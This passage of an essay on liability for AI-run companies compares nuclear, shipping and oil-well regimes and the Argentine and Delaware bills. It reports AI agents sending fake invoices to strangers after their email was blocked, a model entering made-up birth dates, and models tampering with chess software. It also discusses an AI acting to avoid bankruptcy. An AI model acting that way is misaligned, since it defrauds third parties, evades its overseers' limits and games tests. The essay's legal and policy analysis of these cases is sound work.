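- TEPCO makes an extra payment that depends on its profits. It has varied from nothing to ¥230 billion a year.
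- The public body owns TEPCO shares and plans to sell them for an average of ¥1,500. They averaged ¥615 in the year to March 2026.

If everything goes to plan, the state will recover the money by 2050. If the share price and TEPCO's extra payments stay at their current levels, it will take until 2065. Taxpayers cover the interest on the state's borrowing, and that interest would be about ¥102 billion a year at March 2026 rates.

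The payments by Japan's other nuclear operators resemble the second layer of the American Price-Anderson scheme, except that Japan imposed them after the accident. Those operators therefore had no chance to inspect the plant beforehand, whereas American operators at least know in advance that they may have to pay.

Japan's arrangement did far better for victims of the Fukushima accident than the American one would have. The damage at Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a combined liability limit of about $48 billion. Japanese utilities asked for a cap after the accident. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, policymakers kept unlimited liability because local residents and the wider public would be unlikely to accept a cap.

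TEPCO's shareholders kept their shares, which would probably have become worthless in an ordinary bankruptcy. The company lost ¥454 billion in the year to March 2026, mainly because of the cost of dismantling the plant (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss*, 2026). It needs about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and dismantling, and in December it was considering letting outside companies buy a majority of its non-nuclear business (*TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz*, 2026).

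Fukushima also roughly tests Hansmann and Kraakman's guess that a catastrophic judgment would rarely exceed about five times a listed company's value. Under their pro rata rule, someone with ¥100,000 of TEPCO shares in January 2011 would have owed at most about ¥430,000 for compensation, and less if TEPCO had paid part of the bill from its own assets. That would be painful, but few people would lose their homes over it. Their estimate held up even in one of the most expensive industrial accidents in history, though only because TEPCO was so large.

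### Ships worth nothing after the accident

Congress capped the liability of shipowners a century before it did the same for reactor owners. An 1851 law lets a shipowner limit most claims from an accident to the value of the ship after the voyage, plus what it earned for carrying its cargo. The limit does not apply if the owner knew about the fault that caused the accident, so an owner who leaves everything to the captain is better protected than one who inspects the ship. Congress wanted American shipping to compete with the British fleet, whose owners had a similar limit. The American fleet still shrank badly in the following decades, partly because of the Civil War and the change to iron ships.

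An American law from 1851, still in force, lets shipowners ask a court to limit their liability to the value of the ship after the accident, plus the payment due for carrying its cargo. A sunken ship is worth almost nothing, so the limit can be lowest when the accident is worst. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit rocks off Cornwall and spilled about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil. In an American court, its owner claimed a limit of $50, the value of the one surviving lifeboat. When the container ship *Dali* brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, its owner and manager asked a court to limit their liability to about $44 million, though the bridge will cost billions to replace.

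Many shipowners protect themselves further by putting each ship in a separate company, so the victims of a spill can normally claim only against the company that owned that ship. Britain recovered some of its costs from the *Torrey Canyon* spill because the owner had a second tanker, which a one-ship company would not have had. Officials arrested that tanker in Singapore, and the owner and the company that had hired the *Torrey Canyon* settled for £3 million.

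After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which replaced the 1851 limit for oil spills in American waters. The owner and operator are liable without proof of fault, up to an amount that depends on the ship's size. The limit for a large tanker was originally $1,200 per gross ton, or $120 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. The owner and operator lose the limit if they were grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. A fund financed by a tax on oil can pay up to $1 billion per spill when the owner's money runs out.

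The Act also deals with one-ship companies. Any ship over 300 gross tons needs a certificate from the Coast Guard proving that the company responsible for it can pay up to its liability limit, and victims can claim directly from whoever guaranteed the money. A company with few assets therefore can't bring a tanker into an American port unless someone with money guarantees that amount.

The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's ships refused to provide these guarantees because they did not want victims to sue them directly. Shipowners warned that tankers would stop coming, but new specialist insurers sold the guarantees and oil deliveries continued.

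Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It's impossible to say how much of the drop came from the Act's liability rules, because the Act also required double hulls, spills were falling around the world, and every oil company had just watched Exxon spend billions of dollars on one accident.

### Texas oil wells

Better evidence comes from Texas, where many small companies each run only a few oil or gas wells. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it so that oil and salty water don't leak into the groundwater. Small operators often went bankrupt before doing this and left the job to the state.

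In 2001 Texas required oil and gas operators to post a bond, a guarantee that an insurer or bank will pay the state if the operator doesn't. Insurers set the price based on a company's finances and safety record, according to an American Economic Association summary of the research. The rule took effect for each company at its yearly licence renewal, so researchers could compare companies that already had to comply with similar ones that did not yet.

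Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small companies polluted substantially less and produced less oil and gas under the new rule. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The rest had come from expensive wells that may have been doing more harm than they were worth. An earlier draft reported that about 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately. These were mostly small companies, and they were more likely to have poor environmental records.

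This is the clearest test of what happens when judgment-proof companies have to show that they can pay. The industry survived, and most of the companies that dropped out were ones whose departure helped their neighbours. But leaking wells are small, common accidents. A company with a hundred or more wells could meet the requirement with a $250,000 bond, and insurers could learn what went wrong from thousands of companies.

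Operators can still avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023 and found that owners tend to sell wells as the wells age and earn less. The least valuable wells are especially likely to go to companies with little money. The new owners get about as much out of the wells but are less likely to plug them.

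### The nuclear precedent for AI

Trout proposes a version of the nuclear scheme for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They alone would be liable for catastrophic accidents, without proof of fault, and the law would cap their liability and require them to buy insurance.

He argues that a cap does little harm if it is well above what a company owns, because it then takes nothing away from the victims. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. Compulsory insurance would also correct for optimism. The developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to push ahead fastest, and a premium makes it pay for the risk now.

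Trout expects insurers to behave like regulators, as they do with reactors. Nuclear insurers have few past disasters to go by, so they send engineers to inspect plants and model how an accident could happen. Insurers usually hesitate to pay for safety research because their competitors benefit too, but a single pool has no competitors.

Price-Anderson does not meet Trout's condition for a harmless cap. A utility worth tens of billions owes at most $166 million for each of its reactors, so the cap protects money that victims could otherwise claim. Trout's proposal would be stricter than Price-Anderson but hard to insure. If insurers can cover only about $20 billion, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests, nine-tenths of a $200 billion liability would be left without private insurance. Trout would have the government insure what private insurers can't. That protects victims,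 but the subsidy objection applies to the government's share unless developers pay a fair price for it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. It acknowledges the objection that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are under central control, face clear physical limits and cause distinct disasters, and replies that it is comparing AI with power stations, not weapons. But the objection largely applies to power stations too, because they have licensed operators and fixed addresses, and a meltdown is easy to identify.

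All of these schemes depend heavily on those features. The American nuclear scheme has only 95 reactors to charge, and engineers can study how a particular pump or valve might fail. The Coast Guard can turn a tanker away from port, and Texas regulators know how many wells each company has. The law can therefore set the amount of cover per reactor, per ton or per well. AI agents have no obvious equivalent unit, since a company can copy them in seconds and run them on rented computers in another country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. Companies would be easiest to count, but if the law set the amount of cover per company, anyone who wanted to pay less could put more agents into each one.

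## What changes when AI agents run the company?

Slaves managed some Roman businesses, though the law did not treat them as persons. A slave could not own property, and creditors could not sue him for a debt. But a master could hand a slave a fund, called the *peculium*, and leave him to run a bakery or shop with it. The fund legally belonged to the master, though the slave traded with it as if it were his own.

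Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti argue in *Depersonalization of business in ancient Rome* (2011) that Roman businesses run by slaves worked much like modern corporations. Limited liability in these businesses began as a concession to creditors, according to the working paper *Early elements of the corporate form* (2009). At first a master was not liable for a slave's transactions at all. Later, creditors could claim against the master up to the value of the fund the slave managed.

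The limit didn't always hold. Suppose a master gives a slave called Stichus 10,000 sesterces, and Stichus ends up owing a grain dealer 15,000. What the master owed depended on what he had done, and the jurist Gaius set out the rules in the second century:

- If he had only provided the fund, the dealer could collect up to 10,000, minus anything Stichus owed the master.
- If he knew that Stichus was trading with the fund, he could not take his own share first and had to divide the trading stock with the other creditors.
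- If some of the proceeds had reached the master's own pocket, the dealer could claim those as well.
- If he had ordered the deal, or had appointed Stichus to manage the bakery, he owed the full 15,000.

Creditors tried to get past the limit. In *Callistus's Case*, Zwalve describes a creditor who asked the emperor Alexander Severus in 222 on what ground he could sue a slave's owner for more than the fund held.

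Victims of wrongful harm had a different claim. If Stichus injured someone, his master could either pay the damages or hand Stichus over to the victim, so the master could lose no more than the slave. But a master who had known about the wrong and could have stopped it had to pay in full.

These rules would be hard on many owners of AI-run businesses. Someone who appointed an AI agent to manage a café would be liable for all the café's debts to its suppliers. An owner who gave the agent some money and didn't interfere would risk only that money, much as the American shipping law of 1851 favours owners who leave everything to the captain.

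Historians disagree about how close the Roman business came to a company. *Incomplete Organizations* points out that the fund lacked entity shielding, because business creditors had no first claim on business assets. Slave-run businesses stayed small or medium-sized, which *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-run Businesses* attributes to governance problems and limited credit. The legal historian Andreas Fleckner adds that Roman law made it difficult to commit capital for the long term (abstract in Legal History Blog, *Fleckner on Roman Business Associations*, 2014), a problem the Dutch East India Company solved with permanent capital. The Roman record suggests that capping the owner's loss is not enough to produce large companies.

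Another difference is that the Roman manager was human. His master could punish him, and he could hope to buy his freedom out of the profits.

### What AI-run businesses do now

AI agents already run real shops and websites. Most are experiments that lose money. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has set up several. Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had helped build into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

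In April 2026 the company put Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and advertised for staff, while human baristas made the coffee. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of that was set-up cost, but in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and the fees for running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

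The newest models did no better in a larger trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end of the trial. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, excluding computing costs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and spent little, and it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising.

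Three days is a short time to judge a new business, and Andon Labs thinks the models are getting close to running one profitably. They already do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine business with about $15,500 on average.

The most worrying trial is Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Each model got $300, an unlocked computer, and an instruction to make as much money as it could. In 72 hours, the models earned nothing from customers. Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, emailed people offering to check computer code for a fee until its email services blocked it. It then sent 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, to strangers who had ordered nothing. The block didn't stop the invoices because the payment company Stripe emails them itself. Bottleneck Labs stopped the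 run when complaints arrived, and cancelled the invoices.

All these businesses opened under existing law, and the human organisations behind them paid the bills. AI-run businesses evidently don't need a new legal form to exist, though the organisations behind them may well have limited liability themselves.

### How much capital they need

The second step in Milei's argument is that AI-run companies need large investment pooled from many people. The developers of the most advanced models do need it, because they spend billions of dollars on chips and data centres. But they are ordinary companies with human directors, and they already have limited liability.

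A business that rents its computing is much cheaper to start. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on everything else. The computing came to about $133 a day per agent, or about $49,000 a year if the agent never stops, and the owner can pay for it as the work goes along. Even Mona's café, which had premises and staff, started with only $21,000. Founders can take sums like these from their savings or borrow them from friends, without a stock exchange or many passive shareholders. Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that most of the benefits of limited liability disappear in companies with only a few owners.

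Cheapness also means that these companies have little to lose. A canal company that failed left a canal behind, but a company that spends its money on rented computing leaves only whatever is still in the bank. Qwen had $300 and billed strangers for $12,350. If they had all paid and Qwen had spent the money on more computing, they would have been claiming against an almost empty account. By Shavell's formula, a company with $300 that might do $12,350 of harm has about 2% of the incentive it should have to prevent that harm.

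This could change as the models improve. An AI-run airline would still need aircraft, and an agent that was good at business might find profitable uses for a lot of money. Trials with budgets of $300 or $1,000 can't show how much capital a successful AI-run company would use. The second step may therefore become true for some companies, and for those the old arguments about passive investors still apply. For a company that runs a few agents on someone else's computers, the step looks false, and limited liability mainly protects owners who could have managed without outside investors.

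### Watching, and counting, the companies

Rules that made owners pay worked better when owners could see what their managers were doing. Owners of AI-run companies can see far more of what their managers do than the shareholders of the City of Glasgow Bank could, who got one false balance sheet a year. Bottleneck Labs, for example, recorded all its agents' messages and actions and published the records.

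The agents took 27,053 actions in 72 hours, or about six a minute. Nobody was monitoring them closely enough to stop Qwen before the strangers complained. *How to Count AIs* argues that the cost of checking every decision would far exceed the value of using an agent, which seems right for small businesses.

Owners can instead require their approval for certain kinds of decision. At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the case and carried out the dismissal (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). This works when someone has foreseen the danger. Dismissals are an obvious thing to review, but few owners would have thought to require approval for sending an invoice.

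Older rules also benefited from companies being few and hard to create. A British canal company needed its own Act of Parliament, and the Comptroller could appoint a receiver for each American national bank that failed. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* page describes a start-up that offers an autonomous company "in just one prompt", run by an agent that tries to maximise revenue and avoid bankruptcy. That may mean a website and a bank account more than a registered legal entity, but registering one would only take more paperwork.

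Owners have long limited their liability by splitting a business into several companies, and AI agents could make this cheaper. An owner who puts ten dangerous plants into ten companies has to pay lawyers and keep ten sets of books, which in practice limits how finely the business can be divided. If agents do the paperwork, an owner could divide it into ten thousand companies, each with too little money to be worth suing. The agents themselves are as easy to multiply. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, Brakel (2026) notes that a developer could copy an AI system into thousands or millions of near-identical versions overnight.

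### Failures that come all at once

Diversification and insurance both depend on most companies surviving when one fails. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI-run companies, each with a 1% chance a year of doing $1 million of harm. It will pay ten claims a year on average, or $10 million. If the failures are unrelated, 25 or more claims in a year would be extremely unlikely, so a reserve of $25 million is ample.

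Suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that a flaw in the model makes them all do the same harm. The insurer's average cost is still $10 million a year, but it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

Investors would have the same trouble. Under the pro rata rule, the investor in the earlier example, with $10,000 in each of 50 companies, could absorb one failure, which cost $18,000. If all 50 failed together, the investor would lose the $500,000 and owe another $400,000. Manne's argument that limited liability lets people diversify safely is stronger here than it was for canals or banks, since shareholders liable for a common failure could not protect themselves by spreading their money. Limited liability would shift the $400,000 to the creditors without reducing the total loss.

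Companies might avoid this by using models from different developers, but the evidence suggests that may not be enough. At Bottleneck Labs a second model, Grok 4.5, also began sending invoices to strangers to get around limits on its email, even though a different company had built it. The two models had the same instructions and tools, which may explain why they behaved alike, but rival AI-run businesses will often share those too.

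Inspection might not catch a shared flaw either. American reactor owners check each other's plants because they share the cost of an accident, and AI-run companies could do the same. But an inspecting agent built on the same model as the agents running the company might well have the same flaw and so miss it.

### Prison and bankruptcy

Harari's case against Milei rests largely on the fact that human managers can go to prison. He published it in the Financial Times four days after Milei's column, warning that legal status would give AI agents "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). The full argument is available in Italian translation as *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (Harari, 2026).

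Harari agrees with Milei that the limited liability company was one of the most important inventions in history. But he says that human executives care more about their own freedom and happiness than about commercial success. Prison would not deter an AI, he argues, and it might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which he compares to death. He cites a study by Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were losing at chess to a powerful program and often cheated by tampering with the software that ran the game.

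Milei, writing from Argentina's Office of the President, replies that Harari's position is inconsistent. He argues that if an AI fears bankruptcy as a person fears death, it has more at stake than an executive who fears prison, so it should stay strictly within the law. He thinks AI-run firms will probably be more cautious than human-run ones, and he promises that any that break the law would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do.

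Harari's two claims are consistent, though, because the fear of bankruptcy has a different effect in a failing company. Suppose an AI-run company has $1,000 left and must pay $5,000 by Friday. It will certainly close if it trades honestly, but if it sends fake invoices, it has an even chance of collecting enough before anyone notices. An agent that cares only about keeping the company alive will send the invoices. A human manager would also face an even chance of being caught and going to prison, and many would let the company close.

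Milei is probably right about an AI-run company that is doing well, and Harari is probably right about one that is not. The directors of the City of Glasgow Bank show that even the prospect of prison does not always deter people who are close to ruin. Milei's argument also doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because an agent with only $1,000 to lose has no more reason to avoid causing $10 billion of harm than $10,000.

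Both men also assume that an AI agent cares whether its company survives, and the trials give mixed evidence. Almost every agent at Bottleneck Labs spent most of its time idle, and one paused for over 40 hours, which suggests they cared little about survival. In Andon Labs' trial, GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. The three models had the same amount of money and the same rules, so the difference most likely comes from how their developers trained them. At least at these small stakes, training seems to matter more than any penalty company law could impose.

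### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, argues that the law can still influence an AI agent directly if it can first identify the agent. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a story about a man who lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

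The three scholars divide the identification problem into two parts. A victim needs to know which human stands behind an agent, which they call *thin* identity. Courts would also need to know which agents share the same goals and so count as one actor, which they call *thick* identity. They illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty commits the crimes and the courts always punish Anna, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. If the twins are content as long as one of them goes unpunished, a court has to punish both to deter them.

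Their solution is the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, describes the main parts. Owners would have to disclose who they are, and the state would give each company a secure digital key. A contract or payment would count as the company's only if it was signed with that key. The agent that held the key could pass on limited powers to other agents, such as permission to spend $50 on advertising.

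The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents need. Whatever an agent's goals are, it can't pursue them without computing power, so a court that can seize the company's assets can threaten the agent. The agent holding the key should therefore avoid harms that would lead to damages, and should lend its powers only to agents that share its goals. Companies whose agents work against one another would waste their money and close.

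This is a good answer to the thin problem. No liability rule helps a victim who cannot find the company, and the three scholars complain that Argentina's bill lacks the registries and keys that would let a victim do so. But registration and legal personality would help victims find the company whether or not its owners had limited liability.

The A-corp has the same weakness in preventing harm as any other company with few assets. If it owns only $1,000 because it rents its computing by the hour, $1,000 is the most a penalty can take from it. In the scholars' online simulation, language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change, but this is evidence about whether agents respond to penalties, not about how large a penalty a poor company can pay.

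Bankruptcies also wouldn't weed out the companies that take the gravest risks. Suppose an A-corp skips a precaution and so runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. After ten years, 99.9% of such companies would still be in business, with more money than competitors that had paid for the precaution. Bankruptcy is quite good at removing companies that fail often, but it removes a company with a tail risk only after the disaster.

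Time is also a problem, because a court case may take three years, while many agents have a task that lasts an afternoon. An agent that has finished its task by then loses nothing if the court takes the company's assets. And if copies of the same model run thousands of A-corps and pursue the same goal, they, like the twins, don't mind which of them gets caught. Closing one company would hardly set the others back. The three scholars recognise this danger in general, and expect agents to sort themselves into companies according to their goals. That might happen where agents compete for money, but copies that want the same thing have no obvious reason to gather in one company, where a single judgment could reach all their assets.

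### Companies that only absorb blame

A company with no assets can be worse than no company at all, because a victim can sue it but collect nothing. Kanojia calls this a "liability sink" in *Fiduciary Black Boxes*. He argues that an AI entity that can't hold assets or be deterred puts more distance between the harm and the people who authorised the system and could stop it happening again. Brakel describes how a company might set up an AI entity to take risks the company did not want to take itself, then let the entity fail when things went wrong.

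Companies can cause harm they can't pay for without using AI. The pesticide maker Life Sciences Products was worth $32 when its fines arrived. AI agents add a plausible excuse. The people who ran Life Sciences knew what they were making, but an owner whose agent chose the harmful method by itself can truthfully say that no human decided on it.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib partly answer this objection. An A-corp can hold assets, and its owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The objection therefore applies mainly to A-corps without assets, but the basic idea of an A-corp doesn't require it to have any.

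Kanojia would keep shareholders' limited liability but make it easier to hold directors liable. If an AI system did something that would have made a human officer liable, a court would presume that the directors had been negligent unless they proved that they had proper controls. Victims would not have to prove what happened inside a model that nobody fully understands. Boards would also have to audit their AI systems and record the results. The proposal fits the evidence from New England's banks that companies are more careful when the people in charge are personally liable, but it would not work for a company with no human directors.

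## What do the Argentine and Delaware bills say about who pays?

An AI agent can't owe anyone money, because the law does not treat software as a person. If Ana uses an agent to run an online shop and the agent cheats a customer, the customer's claim is against Ana. In 2024 Air Canada suggested that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay.

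When several people run a business without registering it, each of them may have to pay its debts. In the bZx case, on which Milei relies, some users who had lost money sued after thieves stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency. In 2023 the judge refused to throw out their claim because they had plausibly argued that bZx was a general partnership and that people holding its voting tokens were partners. In 2024 another federal judge in California let a similar claim proceed against three large investors that had allegedly helped to run a group called Lido DAO. Both were early rulings that did not decide whether anyone had to pay.

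Registering a company avoids this danger, and the owner of an ordinary American limited liability company (LLC) can put AI agents in charge of it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a founder could even write an operating agreement requiring the LLC to do whatever a program decides, then resign as its only member. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, though two LLCs that owned each other might avoid this. Bayern and several co-authors later looked for similar routes in European company law. The software entrepreneur John Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company by itself (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*).

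Argentine law is stricter. According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, it does not recognise a company unless people own it directly or represent another company that owns it.

A human owner can already get limited liability for an AI-run business. The two bills matter because they would change who is responsible for the company and how easily victims can seek compensation beyond its assets.

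### Argentina's automated companies

Milei's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. The bill would replace Argentina's general company law, not just add a chapter on AI. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, describes the bill's main theme as freedom of contract. Two of the forms the bill allows could suit AI agents, and they treat the humans involved quite differently.

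The first is the automated company. Under Article 14 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's bill, *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), a company of any type counts as automated if AI agents or other autonomous systems do its ordinary work without employees. It must record this in its founding documents and put "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause. Its owners owe only what they promised to put in, and Article 18 applies this limit even to unpaid wages and taxes.

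An automated company must have at least one administrator, who must be either a person or a company that appoints a person to do the job. Administrators may let AI make decisions, but Article 102 keeps them responsible for configuring and supervising it. Under Article 101, administrators are not strictly liable, so they pay for harm only if they were at fault, and they do not guarantee the company's debts.

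Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla's drone company were an Argentine automated company with Ana as its administrator. After the crash, the victims could collect the company's $100,000 but would still be owed $300,000. Ben and Carla would owe nothing more if they had paid for their shares. The victims could sue Ana if, for example, she had ignored warnings that the drones were flying too low. If she had supervised the agents reasonably and they had made an unforeseeable mistake, the victims would bear the remaining loss.

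The victims might also ask a court to pierce the veil. Article 3 allows this when someone uses a company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and the victims would not need to prove fraudulent intent. But the bill directs courts to use this power sparingly, and the victims would have to persuade a judge that running a dangerous business with too little money counts as frustrating other people's rights.

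The bill does little to ensure that the company has money. Owners could set its capital at any figure, even one that doesn't match what they contribute. The public registry would be free to search but would hold no financial accounts, so a supplier could look up who owns the company but not whether it can pay.

### Argentina's decentralised companies

The second form is a new type of company for DAOs, the blockchain groups whose rules are written in code. It is closer to Milei's idea of a company without humans. A DAO must have a human legal representative for acts that need a person, but the representative is liable in fewer cases than Ana. The representative pays only for harm caused by acting deliberately, abusing the role, or breaking the law, the company's rules or its instructions. Careless supervision of the software is not listed, though a court might treat some carelessness as a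 breach of the law.

A DAO also needs a promoter, the person who signs the founding document and sets the company up. The Next Web reported that the promoter has unlimited liability, but this ends almost as soon as business begins. Suppose Ben is the promoter and hires a lawyer and a programmer for $8,000 to get the DAO registered. He personally owes them the $8,000 until the DAO is registered, when it takes over the debt and Article 262 releases him. If the DAO's software causes $1 million of harm a year later, he owes nothing as promoter.

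A DAO's code must also let only identified people acquire or transfer stakes, and the registry can cancel the DAO's registration if it doesn't. This would help victims trace the members, but the members would generally owe only what they had promised to pay for their stakes.

The Senate began debating the bill in June (Perfil, *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos*, 2026). The bill then stalled until the government's allies revived it in committee on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026), where specialists disagreed about it (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). The government then decided to amend it, mainly to change its provisions on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). Companies run by AI will have to name a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás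 con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

The effect of the amendment depends on what "responsible" means. If the person pays only for their own carelessness, the amendment adds little, because the original bill already required a human administrator. If the person must pay whatever the company can't pay, victims would be much better protected, but few people with any savings would take the job.

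A rival bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would give an automated company limited liability on the condition that it has a responsible person living in Argentina. That person would answer for whether the system operates lawfully and for obligations to workers, consumers and the tax authorities. If the post stayed empty for 30 days, administrators and any owners who had accepted the vacancy would be personally liable for debts that arose during it. Filling the post would restore their protection, but only for later debts. Companies above a size or risk threshold would also have to insure against harm to third parties, which the government's bill does not require. People who governed or profited from an anonymous DAO would be liable without limit.

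This is a sensible way to use limited liability as an incentive. Owners keep it only while they do things that help victims, such as staying identifiable. Much would depend on where regulators set the insurance threshold, since a company with few sales can still do enormous harm.

### Delaware's capital test

Delaware's draft relies on money more than on a responsible person. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is dated 2 June. No legislator had introduced it by the summer, and the General Assembly will not consider it until 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. An AIC could operate only in a "sandbox", a supervised trial of up to 24 months in which a state committee can exempt it from particular rules.

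An AIC has one owner, called its member, who must put in enough cash at the start to make it "adequately capitalized". Section 81-102 defines this with five tests:

- The company can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the business it does.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount.
- Its cash, or investments that are nearly as safe, at least equals that minimum.

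The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft contains no figure or formula for it. Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and an AIC has $100,000 in cash and debts of $40,000. It passes the fourth test, because its assets exceed its debts by $60,000. The owner can take out at most just under $10,000, because section 81-407 bans any payment that would make the company fail that test.

The fourth test counts contingent liabilities, which are debts that depend on a future event, such as losing a lawsuit. An accident that hasn't happened yet probably doesn't count. An AIC with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage could therefore have the same liabilities under this test as one that designs birthday cards. Officials could still demand more capital under the second test, but they would have to decide how much is enough for such a business.

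The draft excludes banking but no other line of business. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the main drafter, Zeberkiewicz, laughed and said "fair enough", but said he did not think a company would do this. The committee could reject such an applicant.

### The shield and its exceptions

Section 81-303 starts with ordinary limited liability and then strengthens it. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm happened, nobody can hold the owner liable by arguing that the company was merely the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent.

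This addition is probably the main attraction for owners who could form an LLC instead. An AI agent working for a single owner looks a lot like its owner's tool, so a victim might have a good argument that the owner should pay for harm it causes. The draft removes that argument in exchange for capital.

Even a well-funded AIC does not protect an owner who uses the company for fraud or a "willful" breach of the law, or who lets it do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the purpose stated in its founding certificate. The draft defines "willful" loosely enough to include breaches that someone should have known about.

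It is unclear how far the fraud exception reaches. If an owner told an AIC to make as much money as it could and its agent then sent fake invoices, as Qwen did, the owner might not have "used" the company for fraud, since the agent came up with the invoices itself. But a court could also decide that giving an agent that goal without supervision was enough for the exception to apply.

Under section 81-303, if the AIC was short of capital, the victims can again argue that it was the owner's instrument or agent, but they still have to win that argument. Underfunding therefore has a smaller effect than Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, suggest when they describe it as another exception to the shield.

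### Does a large judgment reopen the owner's liability?

Sections 81-402 and 81-403 could matter more than the exceptions. The first requires the owner to keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the second lets the company's creditors enforce that duty.

Suppose the AIC has $100,000 in cash, no debts and a $50,000 minimum when its drone crashes and a court awards the victims $400,000. It now needs assets of more than $450,000 to pass the fourth test. If the duty to top up applies, the owner must pay in just over $350,000, and the victims, who are now creditors, can go to court to force the payment. The company then pays them in full, so the owner would in effect have unlimited liability.

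The text supports this reading fairly well. The duty to top up has no exception for debts from accidents, and section 81-403 would be odd if creditors could never use it when the company owed more than it had. The owner is protected only from liability that arises "solely" from being the owner, and a creditor could argue that the top-up is a separate duty.

There are also good arguments that the owner is protected. Section 81-303 protects the owner from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", which seems aimed at exactly this. Another section limits the owner's liability for claims that arrive after the company has closed to whatever the owner received when it closed. An owner facing a huge judgment could close the AIC at once and argue that there was no longer a company to keep capitalised. The drafters also plainly meant to shield owners from liability.

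The conflict seems to come from combining ordinary LLC wording with a new duty. Members of an ordinary LLC can also owe contributions, but normally only amounts they agreed to in advance, much like uncalled capital. Under the Delaware draft, the amount they owe rises with the company's debts.

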